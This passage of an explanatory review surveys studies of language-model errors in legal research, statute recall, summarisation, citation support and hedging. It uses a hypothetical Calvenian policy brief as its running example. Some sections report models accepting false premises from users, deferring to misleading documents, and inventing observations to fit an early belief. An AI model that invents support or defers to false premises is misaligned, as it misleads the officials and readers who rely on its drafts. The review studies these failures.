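Naming the court that decided a Supreme Court case was trivial because the prompt included the case's citation, and the Supreme Court's decisions have their own series of volumes. Across all tasks and models, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, although GPT-4's errors on citations followed the opposite pattern. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth and were most common for the oldest and newest cases. Prominence and age therefore affect errors about judgments much as they affect errors about academic papers.

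The quotation task shows how strongly a prompt can affect fabrication. Without sample answers, GPT-4 gave a false quotation for 0.1 per cent of appeals cases and GPT-3.5 for none. With three samples in the prompt, the rates rose to 64 per cent for GPT-4 and 100 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 can hardly have quoted thousands of obscure judgments correctly without samples, so it must have declined to answer, which Dahl and colleagues count as not hallucinating. The results on this task don't fit their statements that samples made no substantial difference and that abstentions were rare. Sample quotations in a template for policy briefs might also increase fabrication.

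### Research tools with access to case law

By 2024, the main American legal publishers were selling AI research tools that retrieved documents before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be true if every link leads to a real document, regardless of what the document says. Magesh and colleagues tested the LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024.

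The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with answers that cited nothing for their main claims. A grader who hadn't seen the experts' grades agreed with 85 per cent of a sample of 48 of them.

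| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But the last column, which is calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate largely because it left most questions without a full answer. When the two Thomson Reuters tools answered, they weren't significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The comparison may also exaggerate GPT-4's errors, because it was instructed not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary".

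The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's errors. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of its hallucinations. Ask Practical Law AI stated an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022 and cited three articles that all discussed the change.

Westlaw's tool also repeatedly stated propositions from overturned cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software drafts the text first and then omits citations to any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a filter meant to protect readers leaves them with an outdated claim and no citation to check it against.

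Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so the error rates they found don't measure how often lawyers see errors in daily work. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool soon after the test. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that access to a complete legal database did not prevent false statements about the law.

### Statutes and smaller jurisdictions

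Both of these studies concentrate on American judgments, and much less research counts fabrications about statutes. Many legal benchmarks do cover statutes, however. *NitiBench+*, the test on Thai law, includes an audit of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their reference answers, but only nine identify the version of the statute that an answer relies on. *NitiBench+* also claims that none of the 53 grades models on the version. This seems too strong, because *LexKairos* (2026), a Chinese benchmark in the same audit, tests whether models can identify which version of a statute was in force on a given date.

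Models may fabricate statutes less often than judgments. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent the models mentioned and found hallucination rates of 14.8 per cent for laws and 66.9 per cent for precedents. One of the prompting methods appears to have supplied the text of laws, which would lower the rate for laws.

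How well a model knows a statute depends heavily on the country. Alrajeh tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two free, open models to compare their knowledge of the Saudi data-protection law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is discussed far more online. The questions were in Arabic and English. The models could not consult the laws, but the prompt allowed them to answer "no such article" or "unsure".

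When Alrajeh asked the models which article governs a given matter, they were right 94 to 100 per cent of the time for the GDPR, but only 7 to 40 per cent for the Saudi law. Between 60 and 77 per cent of their answers about the Saudi law cited a wrong article. The language of the question made no consistent difference, so asking in English doesn't help a Saudi official. The models gave 91 per cent of their false citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1, so their stated confidence doesn't help an official spot errors either. Usage limits stopped the experiment at 372 of 720 planned responses, only 55 of them from Gemini, but the gap between the two laws is too large to be due to chance.

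The best models of late 2026 can recall much more about small jurisdictions, and in *NitiBench+* they invented almost none of the Thai provisions they cited from memory. The worst of the 33 models invented 53 per cent. Of the 19,815 citations the models invented, 82 per cent named a law that doesn't exist and the rest gave a nonexistent section of a real law. Training for legal work made only a modest difference to one model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The legal version invented 11.1 per cent of its citations, compared with 14.9 per cent for the ordinary version.

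The 500 questions came from court decisions, so the researchers could compare the models' citations with the court's. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models found 69 to 88 per cent of the sections the court had relied on, but only 36 to 61 per cent of the sections they cited were ones the court had used. The extra citations weren't necessarily mistakes, since many came from the same acts and may have been relevant. The verdicts are a clearer sign of difficulty, since the proprietary models disagreed with the court in 8 to 28 per cent of their answers even when the researchers gave them the correct sections.

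### Whether one law repeals, corrects or completes another

Dahl and colleagues showed language models pairs of Supreme Court cases and asked whether the two cases agreed. The models' error rates were between 45 and 50 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The researchers also asked for the year in which the Court had overruled each of 279 cases, and GPT-4 got at least 72 per cent of these wrong.

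*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for legislation to the false repeal in the Calvenian brief. The EU's official law database records how acts affect each other. The researchers chose seven of these relations: one act may expressly repeal another, implicitly repeal it, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its period of validity or extend its application. They had Gemini 3 Flash write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about the legal effects, based on 880 pairs of acts from 1953 to 2025.

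Each model answered from memory, then with the two acts supplied, and then with altered versions that contained misleading details such as a wrong effective date. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | From memory | With the two acts | With misleading versions |
|---|---|---|---|
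| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Answering from memory, even the best of these models was wrong about how one EU act affected another in about three questions out of ten. EU law is unusually well documented online, so results for Calvenia would probably be worse. Giving the models the acts removed most of the errors. This suggests that retrieval can help, but the experimenters had already identified the two relevant acts. A model drafting the Calvenian brief would first have to identify the Mining Code as relevant, as well as the Groundwater Act.

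Molfetta and colleagues' data provide little evidence for their claim that models particularly struggle to recognise implied repeals. They give Llama's score of 62 per cent as an example, but Llama did equally badly on express repeals, and Gemini got 99 per cent of the implied ones right.

They interpret the results for the misleading versions as excessive deference to authority. The prompt did permit the models to disregard unreliable material, but a lawyer given a copy of an act with a false date would probably make the same mistake unless she remembered the true one. The stronger evidence of deference is that Gemini's score fell from 70.5 to 14.0 per cent, so it got more than half of all the questions wrong after answering them correctly from memory. An outdated copy of a law on a ministry's website could mislead a model in the same way.

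The test also covers only models from 2024 and 2025, and another model wrote its questions. Because the questions are multiple choice, a model can't invent a relation of its own. The test therefore can't measure how often a model writing a brief would falsely claim, unprompted, that one law had repealed another.

### Possible causes of a false relation

Similar names and numbers are one plausible cause. When Alrajeh's models cited the wrong article of the Saudi law, 40 per cent of the citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by one. The law has 43 articles, so random errors would fall that close at most about 14 per cent of the time. Two articles also appeared repeatedly in answers to unrelated questions. Names can mislead retrieval too, as when Lexis+ AI confused the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which concerns the powers of a court, with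 the "clean hands" doctrine, which concerns a claimant's bad faith. These results are about finding the right provision or doctrine, so it is only an inference that a model would similarly write "repealed" because newer acts often repeal older ones on the same subject.

Several studies have tested how models handle amended laws. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), Prior, Schultz and Grabmair put questions about German statutes to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that models applied old rules after legislators had changed them, but also preferred new rules when an older version governed the facts. The second is an error because a new law generally doesn't apply to past events, although there are exceptions, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains for China. Prior and colleagues got much better answers when they restricted retrieval to the version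 in force at the time of the facts. Ordinary web search improved answers inconsistently and tended to favour the newest text.

*NitiBench+* measured how much models' answers worsen when they are given the wrong version of a law. Researchers gave 13 open models the correct sections for 1,670 court questions, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. A panel of three language models graded the answers out of 10 using the Thai bar examiners' rubric. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.79 points where the law had since been repealed, which left the model without the text it needed. It lowered the score by 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, and did not lower it where an amendment had changed only the wording.

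The size of an amendment was a poor guide to its importance. Section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act used to protect certain buyers from "the two preceding sections" but now protects them only from section 115, so changing one cross-reference removed a defence. When the models had the wrong text, they still mostly cited the right section numbers, so checking citations alone would have revealed little of the problem.

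Unlike these court questions, a policy brief usually has to describe the law as it stands today. But the model still needs a text with a date, and somebody has to establish which date matters.

There is less evidence that models mix up jurisdictions. Alrajeh tested for one form of this by asking about rights that well-known GDPR articles grant but the Saudi law doesn't. None of the 15 responses attached the GDPR's article number to the Saudi law, but the sample is small, and a model could still attribute a GDPR rule to the Saudi law without citing the article number. Magesh and colleagues attributed between 23 and 38 per cent of the commercial tools' errors partly to inapplicable authority. That category combines the wrong jurisdiction with the wrong statute, the wrong court and overruled cases, so the figures don't show how often jurisdiction was the problem.

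Sometimes the question itself contains the false relation. For example, an official might ask "When did the Groundwater Act repeal the exemption for farm wells?" when the Act never repealed it. Dahl and colleagues tested this by asking models in what year the Supreme Court had overruled each of 1,000 cases that it had never overruled. GPT-4 supplied a year for 53 per cent of them, GPT-3.5 for 82 per cent and PaLM 2 for all of them. Llama 2 did so for only 3 per cent, but in a similar test about dissenting opinions it often rejected the premise by claiming that a real case or judge didn't exist.

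Later tests found less of this behaviour, though they used different questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected false premises, and agreement with the user contributed to at most 6 per cent of any legal tool's errors. But only 22 of the 202 questions contained a false premise, which limited how many errors such agreement could cause. The models Alrajeh tested accepted a wrong pairing of article and subject in 19 per cent of 52 responses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are especially exposed because they are more likely to start from a popular misconception about the law. A generalist writing a brief on foreign legislation may be similarly exposed.

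Language models can also fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text presented it. This may happen with relations between laws, although none of the experiments described here isolates the effect. It is plausible because an amending act names the law it changes, while the original text of the older law can't mention an act that didn't yet exist. A model that has learned "the Groundwater Act amends section 12 of the Mining Code" might therefore answer a question about the Groundwater Act correctly but present section 12 in its old form when asked about the Mining Code.

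## Tests of shallow understanding and unsupported conclusions

The Calvenian brief's evidence about water meters doesn't support its call for a national regulator. Checking the references and statutes wouldn't reveal this. A reader has to know what each source found and what follows from it.

### Defining a concept and using it

If a policy analyst explains in an interview that an allocation is "Pareto optimal" when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, the official interviewing her will assume that she can also recognise such an allocation. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this assumption can fail for language models, so exams designed for people may overstate what models can do.

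"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. The correct rule is f*, and the rule somebody actually follows is f. People misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Somebody who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions exposes the mistake. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if f = f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers a keystone correctly although its f differs from f*. The name refers to the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

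In the main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were right. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then ended the third line of a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly replied that the two words don't rhyme.

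Even when the models gave the right definition, they failed 40 per cent of both the writing and the editing tasks. They also misjudged a little over 27 per cent of the examples. The published rate for judging examples is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task so that guessing would score 1.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by simulating a stricter keystone that also required correct judgements on several examples. Models that met it were only modestly more likely to succeed on ten further questions.

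The post's other main objection is harder to answer: the study has no human comparison group. Some of the labels are open to dispute, since for the psychological concepts experts had to judge 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer also makes f differ from f*, so a person who understands a concept well but slips once in fifty questions would fail too. The results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply a concept. They don't establish that people would do much better on the same tasks, though the author of the post expects that they would. (The post halves all three failure rates, but only the judging task had been doubled.)

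Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models give consistent answers. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified it as one or the other. The two answers conflicted in about 11 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but below 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

In a broader version, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. About 31 per cent of the grades were not the expected ones. In one case, Claude correctly answered that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a disagreement means that either the answer or the grading was wrong. But the error in the cousin example may be a slip in counting generations rather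 than a mistaken idea of what a cousin is. The two tests also gave very different results for o3-mini, which was almost perfectly consistent in the first but gave an unexpected grade about a third of the time in the second.

### What a lack of understanding can mean

Mancoridis and colleagues describe such mismatches as an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reply that a model's behaviour can't settle whether it understands. A language model runs many mechanisms in parallel, and a reliable one may be present but inactive, misapplied, or outweighed by a cruder one. GPT-4o evidently had some means of telling that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but this didn't control what it wrote.

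Their best example is a small model that earlier researchers, including Vafa, had trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It sometimes predicted physically impossible moves, and those researchers concluded that it was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's activations. The model made errors because its mechanism for locating the taxi on that map failed on unusually long trips and on detours. Good performance can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. One model classified film reviews reliably but depended partly on the names of the actors, and replacing a name often reversed the classification.

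On this account, a model understands something if it contains a sound procedure, it applies the procedure in the right cases, and the procedure determines its output. Researchers can test this only with access to the model's internals. An official deciding whether to rely on a draft needs a narrower measure, which is how often a model that can state a rule, or apply it in a standard case, fails when the case changes.

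Results on tests of understanding depend partly on the prompt. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about people's mental states with questions that require a model to use that information. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on one set of multi-step questions from 38.0 to 66.5 per cent for a Qwen model and from 40.9 to 61.5 per cent for a Llama model. The first scores therefore understated what the models could do, although examples can also reveal what kind of answer a test expects.

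How often a model applies a familiar method where it doesn't work depends partly on the strength of the model. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) pairs ordinary calculations with "traps", in which the usual method no longer applies. It counts only traps whose ordinary version the model had solved, so a failure can't be due to inability to do the ordinary calculation. The failure rate fell from 36 per cent for the weakest of nine model configurations to 3 per cent for the strongest. Allowing a model to reason first reduced failures in every case. Yet on the clearest trap, seven of the nine configurations gave the exact wrong number that the researchers had predicted the usual method would produce.

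A question about a farm well would be a Calvenian version of the trap. A model may correctly state the licensing rule and apply it to a factory, then apply it to the farm too because nothing prompts it to check for an exemption.

Reasoning can also lead a model to overlook a gap in a text. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could detect definitions that researchers had altered. One altered definition said that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, but left out where the failure had to occur. Reasoning models filled in the missing words and accepted the definition, while models without reasoning read it more literally and noticed the omission. The researchers found 78 cases in which both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. They selected these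 cases for that pattern, so the number doesn't show that reasoning does more harm than good. But a missing phrase in a statutory definition can change who needs a licence, and a model that silently fills in the phrase will misstate the law.

### From a sample to a recommendation

Many unsupported conclusions start as loose summaries of real studies. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

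Two coders classed a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained any of three signs that they had become broader. The first is a generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective", which doesn't indicate how many people it covers. The second is the present tense, which presents what happened in a sample as what happens in general. The third is a recommendation. Another coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, agreed closely with the first two on a sample of 100 texts.

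Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows what percentage of the models' summaries of those abstracts had generalised conclusions, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
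| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude more likely to draw generalised conclusions. Across the whole study, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent.

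For the comparison with people, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. These experts write for other experts, so a university press office might have generalised more.

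The paper often treats odds ratios as how many times "more likely" something is, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. It reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions, but 89 per cent of the summaries and 20 per cent of the abstracts contained them, a ratio of about four and a half. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries were generalised, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55 per cent of the models' summaries were.

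A more serious problem is that the main measure largely tracks verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results by type for the four older models. Under every prompt, the same number of summaries became generalised as moved from the past to the present tense. Some of these changes are harmless. One original reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. The older models much more rarely turned a descriptive conclusion into a recommendation (in at most 5 per cent of summaries), and they did the reverse about as often. The study gives no such breakdown for the newer models. It is therefore good evidence that models drop the limits of a finding, but weaker evidence that they add advice.

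The coding can also understate an error. An abstract about women who had diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the summary also turned an association into a cause. That change matters more for policy, because a government can act on a cause.

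The study also reports that newer models overgeneralised more. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did, but with a plain request DeepSeek overgeneralised slightly less than GPT-4 Turbo, and ChatGPT-4.5 less still, at 41 per cent. All ten models are now old, so the trend may not have continued.

In one published example, an abstract concluded that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators" and invited more attention to how the design of information affects behaviour. Claude 2's summary turned this into advice that communicators consider more formal designs, on the grounds that these can improve residents' behaviour.

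The same steps are easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the Audit Office's report on the Sarn valley contained this finding:

> The 60 farms that received meters in 2017 pumped 12 per cent less water that summer than 60 similar farms without meters.

A model might summarise this study as "Water meters reduce pumping on farms", omitting the valley, the single summer, the number of farms and the size of the effect. A later paragraph could then recommend that Calvenia require meters on all farm wells, with every sentence citing the real report by its correct title and date. That recommendation depends on things the Audit Office never measured, such as whether the saving lasts, whether it occurs on farms with other crops, and what meters and inspections cost. Telling the model to state the place, period, sample and size of effect each time the brief uses the study would be safer than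 telling it to "be accurate", though nobody tested that wording here.

### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its link works. But the linked page may be about something else, or it may be on the right subject and still not support the sentence that cites it, as with the Farmers' Union statement.

In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a tool called SourceCheckup to measure separately whether cited links worked and whether the sources supported the answers. GPT-4 wrote a question about each of 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic's website, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five models answered the questions in January 2024 and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into single statements and compared each with every source listed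 in the same answer. *Nature Communications* published a later version as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025).

Only 40 to 70 per cent of the links from the four models without web access worked. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but about 30 per cent of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Across all five models, about 50 to 90 per cent of answers lacked full support.

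The test was lenient in that a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even if the model had cited a different one. It didn't penalise irrelevant sources, although Wu and colleagues separately counted links that supported nothing in the answer. GPT-4 judged its own answers as well as those of other models. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, its verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88 per cent of the time, a higher rate than the doctors' average agreement with one another. An unsupported statement may be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the sources given.

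Since 2024, companies have introduced "deep research" systems, which plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises several tests of them. In DRBench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI's system and 94 per cent of those from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 40 citations would contain about nine unsupported claims if it came from OpenAI's system and two or three if it came from Claude.

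DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, gives a less favourable result. The best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality and 68 per cent for factual accuracy, the two areas where systems did worst. These scores come from a grading scheme, so they can't be compared directly with DRBench's figure, which is a share of citations. The same summary describes a system with citation precision of about 85 per cent, whose remaining errors were mostly inaccurate paraphrases and connections not found in the sources. Invented sources were a smaller problem. One would expect this pattern when a model has real documents to work from, and the legal research tools with retrieval failed in a similar way.

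Citation accuracy covers only sentences that have citations, so a system could get a perfect score and still draw the wrong conclusion from its sources. *ReportBench* (2025) also collects uncited factual claims from research reports, separately from cited ones. But its instructions exclude opinions and analysis, so a sentence beginning "Calvenia should therefore" would probably not enter either group.

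Even a source that supports a sentence may be a bad one to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether its design, age, population and authority make it adequate for the reader's purpose. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI summary presented an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The article was real and did contain the claim. A policy brief that relies on a meter manufacturer's press release has the same problem, though it is less obvious.

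*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research systems attach specific evidence to each key claim and show where sources contradict one another, because a log of the pages a system visited doesn't show which passage supports which sentence. This would make checking faster, though someone would still have to read the passages.

### Invented and misread figures

A misread figure is harder to detect than an invented one like the Calvenian brief's 38 per cent, because the misread figure appears in the source. If inspectors had found that 38 per cent of the wells they visited after complaints had no licence, a brief could cite their report and quote the number correctly but wrongly apply it to all farm wells.

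SourceCheckup reduces this risk by splitting compound statements. One answer in the test put the rate of disease from iron overload among people with a certain genetic variant at 28.4 per cent for men and 1.2 per cent for women. The tool split this into two statements, one for each sex, and checked each. A search for the numbers alone would have passed the answer even if the two rates had been swapped.

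A model can also label a number correctly and then misuse it. In one case from the environmental-science test, a model's notes described a quantity as an average over a layer, but its calculation treated the quantity as a flow across the surface. An official who read only the notes would have found nothing wrong. To catch the same error in a brief, she would have to redo the arithmetic and check at each step what the number measures and over what period.

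### Carrying an early error forward

Because a model continues from its own text, an error in the first paragraph can affect the rest of a draft, which is known as snowballing. Once the model has written in the Calvenian brief that the farm exemption was repealed, it can reasonably go on to count unlicensed farm wells as violations, then describe compliance as poor, then look for an institution to blame. Correcting the first sentence would not correct the ones that followed from it.

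*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles of the kind websites use to exclude bots. In 293 failed attempts, the models typically formed a wrong belief in the first few steps, and more than four-fifths of their reasoning was based on a wrong belief. Sometimes a model worked out all or most of the correct solution but didn't adopt it. In 74 per cent of these attempts, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot, which made the picture appear to fit its belief.

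These inventions were more common in longer reasoning, occurring in 58 per cent of the shortest quarter of failed attempts and 85 per cent of the longest quarter. Longer reasoning offers more opportunities to invent something, and difficult puzzles may cause both long reasoning and invention, so length itself may not be the cause. The sample also excludes attempts in which a model corrected an early mistake and succeeded. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat long reasoning as a sign that a model has checked its starting point.

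*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, shows how errors accumulate when a request demands more facts than a model has. Models had to complete numbered lists of up to 25 items, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, of which there are five. Small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger models and those tuned to follow instructions invented more new ones. When the list concerned a person who didn't exist, invented answers rose from about 15 per cent in models with under a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones. Within an output, models tended to move from correct items to invented ones and then to repetition.

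The models were Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all far weaker than current ones, and one version of Llama 3 often stopped early instead of filling the list. The experiment also does not show that one invented item causes the next, since a model may run out of facts. But policy templates often make similar requests. A form that asks for five case studies of well licensing when only two exist creates the same pressure to fill the list, and models are no longer likely to respond by repeating themselves, which a reader would notice at once.

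In a deep research system, errors can also pass from one component to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies systems in which one component plans the work, several others write short research notes, and a final one writes the report. According to its instructions for human checkers, each note numbers its own references, so source 3 in one note may differ from source 3 in another. The checkers compare each sentence of the report with the plan, the notes and a list of verified sources, which can show whether the final component distorted a note or attached the wrong reference number. But if a note misread the Audit Office report, the final sentence can match the note and still be wrong, and checkers can find the error only by reading the Audit Office report.

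### Writing towards a conclusion already chosen

Officials often commission a brief after a minister has made up her mind. A request to "show why Calvenia needs a national well regulator" removes the option of reporting that the evidence is inconclusive. If the model has no study that supports the regulator, it can say so and disappoint the user, cite a study about something else as if it applied, or invent one.

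Two findings suggest that such requests could increase fabrication. Dahl and colleagues found that when a question assumed that a court had made a decision it never made, older models often supplied a year for it. In *TuringSpace*, models invented observations to support a belief, although the belief was their own and not imposed by the user. Neither experiment asked for a persuasive document, and none of the tests in this section graded a policy brief or compared an open question with a request to defend a fixed answer.

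Such a comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could assemble a file of real documents on well licensing that doesn't settle whether a national regulator would work better. They would give the file to the same model with instructions to argue for the regulator, argue against it, or assess the case. Half of the prompts would also say that "the evidence is insufficient" is an acceptable answer. Experts who didn't know which instructions the model had received would then count invented sources, misread figures and conclusions that the file doesn't support. If the one-sided instructions produced more of these errors than the neutral one, the request would be the cause, since the documents and model would be the same. Comparing prompts with and without the added statement would show how much of the effect a ministry could remove by rewording its template.

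## Experiments on why the text does not hedge

A false statement does less harm if its wording warns the reader. A hedge might have prompted the Calvenian official to look for a count of unlicensed wells, but a flat "38 per cent" gave her no reason to. Whether a model hedges depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: the probability it assigns to its answer as it writes, the confidence it reports when asked, and how sure its wording sounds when nobody asks.

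Suppose the official asks a model 100 questions about fees and dates. Half concern a national law that lawyers and newspapers have discussed for years, and the rest concern provincial rules that few people have written about.

| | 50 questions on the national law | 50 questions on provincial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Probability inside the model | 90% | 40% |
| Right answers | 45 | 20 |
| Confidence stated when asked | 90% | 90% |
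| Wording when nobody asks | "The fee is 40 crowns." | "The fee is 60 crowns." |

This hypothetical model's internal probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is 50 points too high for the provincial rules. Its unprompted wording is the same for both groups, so the official can't tell which answers to check.

The model would also be calibrated if it stated 65 per cent confidence for every answer, because 65 of the 100 answers are right, but this would not help anyone choose which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, therefore separate calibration from discrimination, which is how well a measure of confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The internal probabilities in the table have an AUC of 0.77, while a constant 65 per cent has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. Yona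 and colleagues found that published AUCs for real models on factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so models usually contain some information about which of their answers are doubtful.

Asking a model how sure it is often fails to reveal that information. The models Alrajeh tested, for example, stated high confidence in most of their false citations of data-protection law. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which the confidence models stated in their explanations averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the explanations' quality.

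A plain sentence also conveys confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a few sentences that five people rated from 0 to 100 for how certain they sounded. One that began "I'm positive that" averaged 90, a plain statement that two people first met in South Carolina averaged 78, and one containing "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55. These are single examples, but they suggest that a reader would think "The fee is 60 crowns" was much more than 40 per cent likely to be true.

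### How firmly models word their guesses

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared models' wording with their internal confidence. For an answer containing n claims, they define

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Here dec(A) is the probability a reader would give claim A on the wording alone, and conf(A) is the model's confidence in it. To estimate conf(A), the researchers asked the model the same question 20 more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the first. If the wording expresses no doubt (dec = 1) and the model's confidence is 0.4, faithfulness is 0.4. It would be 1 if the model added a hedge that readers took to mean 40 per cent. Needless hedging also lowers the score.

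Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on questions about obscure subjects and on questions people had typed into Google. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged any answers, although their confidence was often low. The researchers then scored how well the wording of the answers matched the models' confidence, weighting all levels of confidence equally. A model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5 on this measure, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

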